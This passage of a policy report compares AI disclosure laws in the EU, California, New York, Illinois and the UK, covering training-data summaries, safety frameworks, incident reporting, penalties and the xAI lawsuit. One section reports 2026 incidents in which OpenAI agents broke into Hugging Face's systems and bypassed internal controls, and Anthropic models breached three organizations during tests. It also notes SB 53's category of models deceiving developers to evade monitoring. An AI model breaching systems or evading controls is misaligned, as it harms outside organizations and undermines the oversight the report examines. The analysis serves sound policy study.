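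A European summary would tell her more. No major developer's summary was available in January, so this comparison uses the template's requirements. Say that a developer scraped 2 million domains. It would have to list the 200,000 from which it took the most content. A personal website with sixty drawings on it would probably be among the 1.8 million that the developer can leave out. If her site did appear, that would come close to confirming that the developer had used her work. If she had posted her work on a large portfolio platform, the platform would probably be on the list, but she couldn't tell whether the developer had used her pages or someone else's.

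The names of public datasets could be more useful to her. If the developer names one that anyone can download and search, she or an artists' organization can look for her drawings in it. She still wouldn't know whether the developer had filtered them out before training. The summary would also identify the developer's crawlers, which she could then block from her website, though this wouldn't affect drawings the developer has already collected.

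For domains missing from the list, the Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders who ask whether the developers scraped protected works from a particular domain and trained on them. This is almost what she needs, but developers don't have to answer, and the answer would concern a website instead of a drawing.

### Which disclosure serves which aim

Shen and colleagues sort data disclosures into two levels, descriptions of the data and access to it, and subdivide each. The table adds how far the two laws go.

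| Level | What outsiders receive | Do the EU summary and AB 2013 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: dataset information | Size, types and sources of data, personal or copyrighted content, processing | Yes, in general terms |
| 1b: supply-chain information | How and when the developer acquired the data, licenses, consent, vendors, contracts, treatment of data workers | Partly, for example on collection periods and licensing; nothing on workers' pay |
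| 2a: membership access | A yes or no on whether a given item was in the data | No |
| 2b: subset access | Samples or portions of the data | No |
| 2c: full access | The whole dataset | No |

Even full access to the training data would not reveal most of level 1b, because a complete copy would not show who consented to the data's use or how much workers earned for labeling it.

Shen and colleagues then match each aim of a disclosure law with the least disclosure that would serve it. They use the term "specification gap" for the difference between this minimum and what the law requires. A shopper who wants to avoid products trained on personal data needs only a description at level 1a. Someone who wants to know whether a model's data represents the wider population needs a large random sample or the entire dataset. A description of how the developer removed test questions from its training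 data could partly reassure the hospital, but the hospital would need membership access to check whether particular questions were in the data.

A description of the licenses on training data helps someone judge whether a developer generally obeys licensing law. A creator who wants to know whether a model was trained on her copyrighted work needs the developer to answer a membership query, and Shen and colleagues find that no current policy requires this.

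They are right about most creators, but when a developer names a public dataset that anyone can search, a description at level 1a lets a creator run the query herself. Naming these datasets is probably the most useful part of the European template for individual artists. It doesn't help with private datasets or the developer's own crawls, where the template is also least specific.

Even if the illustrator learned that a developer had trained on her drawings, she might have no claim against it. Shen and colleagues note that American courts are still deciding when training on copyrighted works is fair use, meaning lawful without permission. Either way, she could use the information to decide whether to block crawlers or seek a license for later work.

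### The price of silence

A second gap, between what a law requires and what companies do, depends on enforcement, where the two laws differ most. AB 2013 does not name an agency to enforce it, set a penalty or provide for audits. Shen and colleagues expect it to be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows the attorney general to seek up to $2,500 per violation. They doubt that the state has much expertise in AI, and without a standard form its lawyers would have to judge each loosely worded document individually.

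Private citizens can sue under the same law, but only if the developer's failure to disclose cost them money. The illustrator would find this nearly impossible to prove. She might show that a developer had copied her drawings, but she would also have to show that she lost money because she wasn't told. Even if she won, she could get only an injunction or her money back, so she would do better to sue for copyright infringement.

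Publishing an accurate list of training sources can cost a developer far more than the fine for not doing so, because the list helps people discover and support copyright claims. Suppose a developer faces a possible liability of $1 billion, and an exact list would raise the chance of having to pay by one percentage point. Publishing it would cost the developer $10 million on average, equal to 4,000 of the maximum Californian penalties. The $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid to settle with authors equals 600,000 of them.

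The penalty under AB 2013 depends on how a court would count violations, which the law leaves open. A missing statement might count as one violation, with a trivial penalty, or as one for every Californian who used the product, in which case the developer of a popular chatbot could owe an enormous sum. That uncertainty may be one reason the largest companies did post something.

The same calculation gives a different result in Europe. A company with €10 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million. If honest disclosure would cost it about €10 million, publishing would be the less expensive choice if the chance of the full fine exceeded one in thirty. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, which can be a much larger share of turnover.

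Shen and colleagues expect that a rational developer may choose not to comply. The three large developers that posted statements in California instead complied in general terms, which is cheaper. A plaintiff learns almost nothing from a statement that datasets "may include" protected material, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that it isn't the high-level summary the law requires. Larger fines alone would not fix this. Developers also need to know what counts as too vague, which the European template makes clearer than AB 2013 does, and someone has to reject statements that fall short.

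Nobody yet knows how firmly the EU or California will enforce its law. The AI Office gained its powers over these models only in August 2026, and in October Sharron and colleagues still described enforcement of AB 2013 as a possibility. Any case under either law would therefore be too recent to have changed how developers write their summaries. The AI Act gives individuals no express right to sue, so European rightsholders depend on the AI Office to act against a poor summary.

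Shen and colleagues' third gap, between disclosure and effect, is harder to study this early. They argue that even a truthful summary changes nothing if readers cannot understand it or have no alternative. A developer might also comply by listing thousands of sources in no useful order. The European list of domains could easily become such a document. A list of 200,000 names would be too long to read through, but a publishers' association could search it for its members' sites in seconds if the developer released it as a data file instead of a scanned page. Shen and colleagues' evidence for this gap comes largely from other industries, because no study has yet measured whether developers changed their data practices in response to either law.

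### What a regulator learned by asking

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of either summary, but its data-protection regulator, the ICO, has used existing laws to obtain changes from ten developers. The ICO, formerly the Information Commissioner's Office and now the Information Commission's Office, began supervising developers in 2025, choosing them for their market share, the risk in their training data and the likelihood that they were breaking the law. Its October 2026 report covers Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. An eleventh developer, xAI, left the program when the ICO opened a formal investigation into its Grok system.

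In December 2024, before the program started, *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*, by the ICO's executive director for regulatory risk (Almond, 2024), reported a serious lack of transparency about training data. Two years later, after questioning the companies, the regulator found much the same weaknesses. *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm TLT, gives examples. Developers used vague phrases, such as a warning that training data "may incidentally include personal data". They spread privacy information over several documents and often left it unclear whether a notice applied to their users or to people whose data they had taken from elsewhere. Some routinely refused requests from individuals.

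The regulator also found that many developers do not sufficiently understand whether their training data contains personal data, according to the National Law Review. A published summary would be unlikely to reveal this. AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their data contains personal data, but a company that has never checked can only guess or write "may include", so a duty to publish has to come with a duty to find out.

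The ICO is stricter about sensitive information, such as data about health or religion. It presumes that a developer is likely to be processing such data unless the developer can show that its datasets contain none. A developer therefore can't gain from not knowing what its datasets contain. Economists expect buyers to make a similar unfavorable assumption about a seller that doesn't disclose, but buyers of AI models rarely do.

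Several developers responded by publishing separate privacy notices about model training, and others rewrote their existing notices. According to the law firm Hunton, the ICO now expects developers to explain what data they use, where it comes from, how they process it, and how people can object. The companies have also promised better evidence that their safeguards work.

These results deserve some caution because the ICO is reporting on its own program, and its announcement combines changes companies have made with changes they have only promised, without saying which company did what. The ICO also concedes that current training methods make complying with the law technically difficult, and it has taken the problem to the government. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* notes that existing law already covered the practices at issue, so the companies were partly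 promising to meet obligations they already had.

The British approach still has an advantage over a published summary, because the ICO could ask follow-up questions, compare a company's answers with its legal duties and reject vague ones. Wan and colleagues saw a milder version of this with the Transparency Index, when companies added disclosures after seeing their draft scores. But the public gets only what the regulator reports and what the companies then choose to put in their notices.

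Data-protection law also provides something similar to a membership query. People in the UK and the EU have a right of access, which lets them ask an organization whether it is processing personal data about them and obtain a copy. In principle, this right covers training data, though Shen and colleagues do not count it when they conclude that no policy requires membership access. In practice it has provided little such access, because developers struggle to find one person's data in a huge dataset. The right covers personal data, not copyright. The illustrator could ask about her name and the biography on her website, but a drawing that nobody could connect with her would probably fall outside it.

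### Facts without reasons

Orr raises a more basic objection to both laws. Even a complete account of a dataset's contents, he argues, would not explain why the developer included them, and people need those reasons to challenge the choice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own web crawlers, but outsiders do not know how those crawlers find and prioritize new pages. Research on other crawlers suggests that such methods can favor older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. A summary that lists domains would show which sites were collected, but not whether anyone intended that selection.

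He adds that dataset documentation usually presents a series of improvised decisions as a plan, which hides where the developer could have decided differently. He therefore doubts that more detailed summaries of the current kind would make developers more accountable.

The objection is strongest for people who worry that a model represents some groups badly, such as speakers of a language with few well-linked websites. It matters less to the illustrator, who can decide whether to sue or ask for a license fee without knowing why a crawler visited her page. The laws fail her because they don't require disclosure of individual works.

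Developers' reasons for their choices would also be harder to verify than facts about the data, because a regulator with access to the data can count its images but cannot test a claim about what engineers were thinking two years earlier. If a law only required developers to explain their choices, they would probably write the same tidy accounts that Orr criticizes. Records that engineers made at the time, such as crawler settings and rejected alternatives, would be better evidence, but neither AB 2013 nor the EU summary requires developers to publish them.

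## Have safety-disclosure laws told the public about risks and incidents?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they manage severe risks and the results of their assessments of new models. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which begin to apply in 2027. These laws give the public a firmer right to read developers' safety documents than voluntary promises did. They do much less to inform the public about incidents, because developers report those to government offices that keep the reports confidential. When models made by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems in 2026, the public apparently found out because companies chose to announce it.

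### What California makes developers publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier models", meaning foundation models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including any later fine-tuning (AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

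The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. A model that gave thousands of patients slightly wrong dosage advice would fall outside this definition, even if more than 50 of them died.

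A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

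Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller company's report must give only seven basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include all this in a system card, the long document many developers already publish with a model.

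Developers may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing but can't easily judge whether the reason is good.

Outsiders can't be sure which models SB 53 covers. The threshold depends on computing power, and the law does not require developers to publish that figure. In the 2025 Transparency Index, only IBM and Writer disclosed it, and neither builds the largest models. A less prominent developer could decide that its model falls just under the threshold without anyone noticing. But the law requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider, among other things,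 whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

### What only the state sees

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
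4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Developers must report three of the four kinds of incident only if actual harm occurs. The Governor of California (2025) described the law as creating a way for companies and the public to report "potential critical safety incidents", but developers would usually not have to report a near miss unless it involved deception by the model.

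A covered developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's public-records law does not apply to these reports, so journalists cannot use it to obtain them. From January 1, 2027, OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report that anonymizes and aggregates the incident information. Because only a handful of companies are covered, OES may have to leave out nearly everything of interest to keep them anonymous.

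Large developers must also send OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are also confidential. They matter because a company can use a powerful model for months before releasing it, and the public report is due only at release.

This would give limited help to the regulator from the first section, who has to judge whether a new model poses a severe risk. SB 53 doesn't expressly let OES demand the full assessments or order new tests. OES reads developers' summaries of their own conclusions, and it is an emergency-management agency, not an AI specialist.

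Employees are the main check on a developer that fails to report. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or has broken the law. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal or other adverse action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

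These protections do not cover telling a newspaper. Engineers whose jobs don't involve safety have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Other states are adding similar rules. Connecticut's protection for certain employees of large frontier developers took effect on October 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. They apply to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, doesn't report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty section does not mention smaller developers.

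The fines are small for the biggest companies. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. A developer would be more likely to comply for fear of a public lawsuit or bad publicity than for fear of the fine.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed a final version that follows California's law more closely (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amendment also replaced a computing-power threshold with California's revenue test for deciding which developers count as large.

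The text published by the New York State Senate repeats most of the definitions in California's SB 53 word for word, but some of its duties are stricter. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Its framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while SB 53 only requires a description of how it "approaches" each one.

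New York is also setting up an office, funded by large developers, within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. The office can write rules and may consider requiring developers to publish more. Large developers must file a statement with the office identifying their owners and contacts, and the office will publish a list of those that have filed. The list will give the public a better idea of which companies the law covers, but not which models. Incident reports stay confidential, and the Act has no whistleblower section of its own.

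Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. It is the first state law to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

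Of the two law firms, Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard, since leading developers operate in all of them, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The statutes better support the first view on what developers must publish, because their lists of topics are nearly identical. But developers will have to meet two different deadlines for reporting incidents and report to offices in three states.

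### What an audit would add

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to determine whether a large developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and release reports. The auditor must describe any material deviation, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site without taking notes.

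Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model for weapons-related abilities before release. The auditor can check that the tests took place and that the published summary matches the results. This improves on SB 53, which leaves the public to take the summary on trust. But the law requires an audit of compliance, not of the model's safety, so a developer that promises weak tests and runs them faithfully could still pass.

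Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the state, and the law also allows redactions when access is requested. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who sees the full evidence. No audits are required before 2028, so the public will have no mandated audit reports to read until then at the earliest.

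Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a weaker form of the conflict of interest that Dranove and Jin describe at bond-rating agencies. The Act doesn't stop a developer from switching to a more lenient auditor the following year.

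California has since passed two laws that could make such audits more reliable. The governor signed both on September 9, 2026. SB 813, listed as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the state to create a framework for qualifying and designating "independent verification organizations". These are outside bodies that would assess the safety, risks and safeguards of AI models and systems, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

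As described there, both laws regulate auditors but do not oblige any developer to hire them. They would matter most if Illinois's requirement, or pressure from customers, creates demand for recognized auditors. They do not yet give the public any new information about particular models. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reported that the governor, in signing them, called on the federal government to adopt "robust, national regulations".

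### Europe: documents for officials

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document more than the American laws do but publish less. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation on, among other things, how they trained the model, how much computing power they used, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. The article requires them to publish only a summary of the training data.

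Wan and colleagues conclude that the Act does not require much public transparency from foundation model developers. This is mainly because of who the Act entitles to receive the information. The electricity planner wants an energy figure that a developer may already have written down for European officials, but the Act gives the planner no right to see it. The hospital is a little better off because its software supplier is entitled to documentation about the underlying model. The hospital can ask the supplier to share what it learned, though the supplier may have promised to keep some of it confidential.

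The EU AI Act places further duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk". They have to assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

A company can show compliance with the Act by signing a Code of Practice written by 13 independent experts, or by other means. The Code's transparency chapter supplies a standard form for the documentation. Signatories are only "encouraged to consider" disclosing this information to the public. Wan and colleagues explain that the Code could not require publication because of the Act's limits.

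The Code's safety and security chapter, for models with systemic risk, has more substance. Signatories give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summarized versions only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They also report incidents to officials, as in California. Deadlines for the first report range from 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The deadline is 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack that involves the model.

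| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 |
| The public sees | Framework and release report | The same, plus a list of large developers | The same as New York, plus a redacted audit report | Training-data summary; in some cases, summaries of signatories' safety documents |
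| Only officials see | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | The same | The same | Technical documentation on request; signatories' full safety documents; incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

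European authorities have more power to follow up. The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer and, if that is not enough, evaluate the model itself. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

### What compliance has produced

Developers had published many safety frameworks before any of these laws applied. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had made frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The existence of a framework is therefore weak evidence that the law has worked. The law does more for the public by making a large developer risk a penalty if it drops its framework or quietly ignores it.

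The laws could also lead developers to promise less. SB 53 requires them to address outside testing but sets no minimum. A company that commits to giving outside testers six weeks with every model can be fined for giving them four, so cautious lawyers have a reason to prefer a promise to "consider external testing where appropriate," which is hard to break. New York's demand for detail should make such vague wording harder to use, depending on how strictly the new office interprets it.

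Frameworks are still hard to compare because each developer defines its own thresholds and SB 53 has no template. One company might treat a model as dangerous once it helps a novice make a known biological weapon, and another only once it helps an expert design a new one. If both reported that their models were below their own thresholds, a reader could not tell which model was safer. Illinois will require summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which would make them easier to collect but not easier to compare.

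In the last edition of the Transparency Index, which scored companies before SB 53 took effect, six of the companies disclosed no risk thresholds, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI. A law limited to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and companies with more than $500 million in revenue may not cover all of them.

Evidence about the European Code is limited. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed it in full when Wan and colleagues finished the 2025 Index, and xAI had signed part of it. These eight companies scored 11.2 points higher on average than the other five. But the gap shrinks to about 4 points without IBM, and Wan and colleagues don't believe the Code influenced the scores, because it came out halfway through their work.

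They do find a sign that the Code affects what companies disclose. Google's latest safety framework covers the risk of harmful manipulation, which the Code lists as a systemic risk. They also expect some signatories to publish more than required to stay on good terms with the AI Office. Bommasani helped write the Code, so he knows it well but also has a stake in its success.

No full assessment of the documents that developers have published under SB 53 seems to exist yet. The closest substitute is Zhu's study of voluntary commitments, which showed that developers often weakened their frameworks without saying so. SB 53 partly addresses this problem. Developers may still weaken their frameworks, but they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. They do not have to mark what changed or keep the old version online, and they make the first judgment about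 whether a change is material.

California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any case under SB 53 by early October 2026. In Europe, the Commission sent information requests in August, when it gained the power to fine model developers. These requests can force a developer to hand over facts it would not publish, and the AI Act allows fines for incomplete or misleading answers. The answers go to the Commission, so the public will learn from them only if the Commission publishes its findings or issues a decision against a company.

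### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage that summer give the main dates. The attack took place from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, and it made this public that month. OpenAI and the outside research groups METR and Redwood published detailed reports on August 26.

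SB 53 was in force throughout, but the incident fits its definitions poorly. No one has reported deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion, which rules out three of the law's four categories. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. CNA reported that OpenAI's agents had bypassed internal controls, but that is not necessarily deception. The state would also have to conclude that the behavior materially increased catastrophic risk, so whether the incident qualifies is arguable.

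If the incident qualified, OpenAI had until August 4 to report it to OES. Under the 72-hour rule that New York and Illinois have adopted, the deadline would have been about July 23. The AI Office could have expected a report by July 25 if it regarded the attack as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, which OpenAI has signed. None of these reports would have been public, and the confidentiality rules also keep outsiders from checking whether OpenAI filed any, unless the company or an authority reveals it.

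Federal law left an even larger gap. CNA's explainer, published on September 16, found no broad federal duty for developers to disclose a model's dangerous behavior, alarming new abilities or deception before concrete harm occurs. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but OpenAI was private. All 50 states require notice when certain personal information leaks. Those laws could have obliged Hugging Face to warn the people affected, depending on what the attackers accessed, but not to explain an AI system's behavior.

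The disclosures about Hugging Face therefore seem to have been the companies' choice. OpenAI did face some pressure to disclose, since the victim had already announced the attack and others might have traced it. The public still learned far more than it would have from compliance with SB 53. It got dates, an attribution and two outside investigations within about six weeks, whereas the state's first report on incidents is due in 2027 and will not name companies.

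On July 30, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured security tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest tests at least three months after they took place. No reported harm comes close to SB 53's thresholds, so the law probably did not require Anthropic to report to the state either.

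Even where a breach qualifies, the deadline starts when the developer discovers it, or in New York and Illinois when the developer has reason to believe it happened. A developer that monitors its models poorly can therefore overlook an incident for months without missing the deadline. The American laws require a large developer to describe how it identifies incidents, and regulators can hold it to that description, but the laws set no standard for how thorough its methods must be. Outside researchers have already filled part of this gap. CNA reports that they identified further incidents that they allege involved agents linked to OpenAI.

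A company that finds alarming behavior in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if there was no data breach, no effect on investors and no injury to consumers. Members of Congress have proposed changing this, including through a bill that would require developers to report a model's attempts to evade human oversight. For now, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, for example by concealing known security weaknesses or exaggerating their safeguards. This gives developers a reason to be truthful in what they publish, but it may also give them a reason to publish less.

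### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no one can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

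The accord and the Illinois law both provide for outside auditors. The accord could work sooner, because companies can appoint auditors now instead of waiting until 2028. But the signatories decide whether the public learns anything from those auditors. The Biden-era commitments are a reason for caution, because most of the companies that promised to protect their model weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. A company that ignores the accord may face criticism, while a large developer that skips its Illinois audit could owe up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

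## What do disclosure mandates cost, and what limits does the law set?

Opponents of disclosure mandates say that publication gives trade secrets to rivals, burdens startups and can help competitors coordinate. The size of these harms depends mostly on what a law requires and in what form, so lawmakers can reduce them. American companies also argue that some mandates violate the Constitution. xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's training-data law, was before a federal appeals court in late November 2026. The court's reasoning could affect most state laws that require AI developers to publish anything.

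### What a rival could learn

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) contains one of the most detailed public versions of the trade-secret objection. The company claims trade secrets in the sources of its data, the size of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them. In its example, most developers looking for legal text would think of court websites, but one that also collected from Justia, a free legal database, might have material that its rivals lacked. If it had to name Justia, they could collect the same pages. xAI adds that disclosing the size of a dataset would help rivals work out what they are missing, and that disclosing cleaning methods would give them hints about which data improves a model most.

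The example does not help xAI much, since anyone looking for legal text would soon find Justia. A private collection, such as legal briefs a developer has assembled itself, is harder to copy, though a rival that learned of it would know what to build. Disclosure should do the most damage when a source is hard to think of and easy to copy. Outsiders can't tell how many such sources there are, and xAI could hardly name them in a public filing.

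xAI had also posted a short summary under AB 2013, which it says reveals no trade secrets. It worries that California will find the summary insufficient and demand more. The cost of the law therefore depends on how much detail the state insists on. Unfortunately, the detail that would help rivals is often the detail that the illustrator needs.

A figure for computing power helps rivals in a different way. Suppose a rival believes that a leading model took twice as much computing power to train as its own. If it learns that the two took the same amount, it knows that the leader has better methods or data and that searching for them might be worthwhile. But outsiders already estimate the computing power behind the largest models, so an official figure only corrects errors in those estimates.

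Lawmakers can reduce these harms by rounding figures, delaying publication or letting companies file confidentially. Each works for some readers and fails others.

Rounded figures are enough for a regulator who only needs to know whether a model passed a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations. But a range as wide as "10 to 100 gigawatt-hours" is too imprecise for an electricity planner's forecast. Planners could instead use exact totals for a whole data center or region, which reveal little about any one model.

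Delaying disclosure helps protect developers when their secrets lose value quickly. xAI released Grok-2 in August 2024, Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok-4 in July 2025. If it had published its data sources for Grok-2 a year late, rivals would have learned about a model that was already two generations old. Developers probably reuse much of their data, so late disclosure would do some harm. The illustrator could still use a list published a year late, since American copyright holders generally have three years to sue, but a hospital choosing a vendor could not wait that long.

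Oregon's drug-pricing law shows how confidential filing can work. Manufacturers report to a state agency, which publishes the information unless it is a trade secret, according to a court brief that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed in support of California. AB 2013 has no such exception. Adding one would answer much of xAI's complaint, but it would work only if the agency were skeptical of companies' secrecy claims. An agency that accepted stock claims of competitive harm, like the one Anthropic gave the Transparency Index, would publish very little.

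### Startups and the "model facts" label

The best-known case on behalf of startups comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *AI Model Facts*, a post for the firm, Perault argues that disclosure rules favor large companies with thousands of lawyers over startups that may not have one. Because mistakes carry penalties, companies have to spend more to make sure their disclosures are accurate, and rules that differ between states add to the work.

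The argument is sound in principle because much of the cost of disclosure is fixed. If compliance cost $300,000 a year, it would take 10% of a $3 million budget and 0.0015% of a $20 billion one. Perault does not estimate the actual cost.

Perault proposes a short fact sheet for each new base model. It could include the model's knowledge cutoff and release dates, the languages it supports, where the company is based, a link to the terms of service and scores on standard tests. Startups that fine-tune someone else's model would not have to publish one, because they may not know how the developer trained it. AB 2013 covers many of those startups, and he is right that they would often be guessing.

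The label costs little, largely because developers already publish most of what is on it. It omits data sources, energy, how much people use the model, and severe risks, so it would leave the widest gaps open. The hospital would get test scores without learning whether the test questions were in the training data.

Size thresholds are another way to limit this burden. California's safety law, SB 53, puts its heaviest duties only on large developers, and the short list of facts it requires from smaller frontier developers resembles Perault's label. A threshold loses little information about severe risks or electricity use if the largest developers account for most of both. It loses more about training data, because a small company can copy millions of drawings. For training data, the European approach of letting smaller companies file a shorter form seems better than fully exempting them.

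### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It claims that the law compels it to speak, takes its property and is too vague.

The property claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. xAI argues that a trade secret has value only while its owner can keep it from others, so forced publication destroys that value, and AB 2013 offers no compensation. But under *Monsanto*, a company has a much weaker claim if it hands over information knowing that the government may disclose it. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that AB 2013 covers systems released before the law existed. A law that covered only future models would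 be easier to defend.

xAI argues that the law is vague because it never defines "dataset" or specifies how "high-level" a summary should be, and that this uncertainty forces developers to disclose too much. The brief statements that OpenAI and Google posted suggest that uncertainty can also lead developers to disclose too little.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's case continued. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less than other speech. He accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The refusal did not settle whether the law is constitutional.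 According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, which was not enough because blocking the law required a likely win. He later paused the case until the appeal ends, and the law stays in force meanwhile.

### Three tests for compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. How well a state has to justify a disclosure rule depends on which test the court applies.

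| Test | What the state has to show | Who supports it here |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis, under *Zauderer* (1985) | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably relates to a substantial interest and is not unduly burdensome | California |
| Intermediate scrutiny, under *Central Hudson* (1980) | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The district court applied an intermediate test |
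| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and fits it tightly | xAI |

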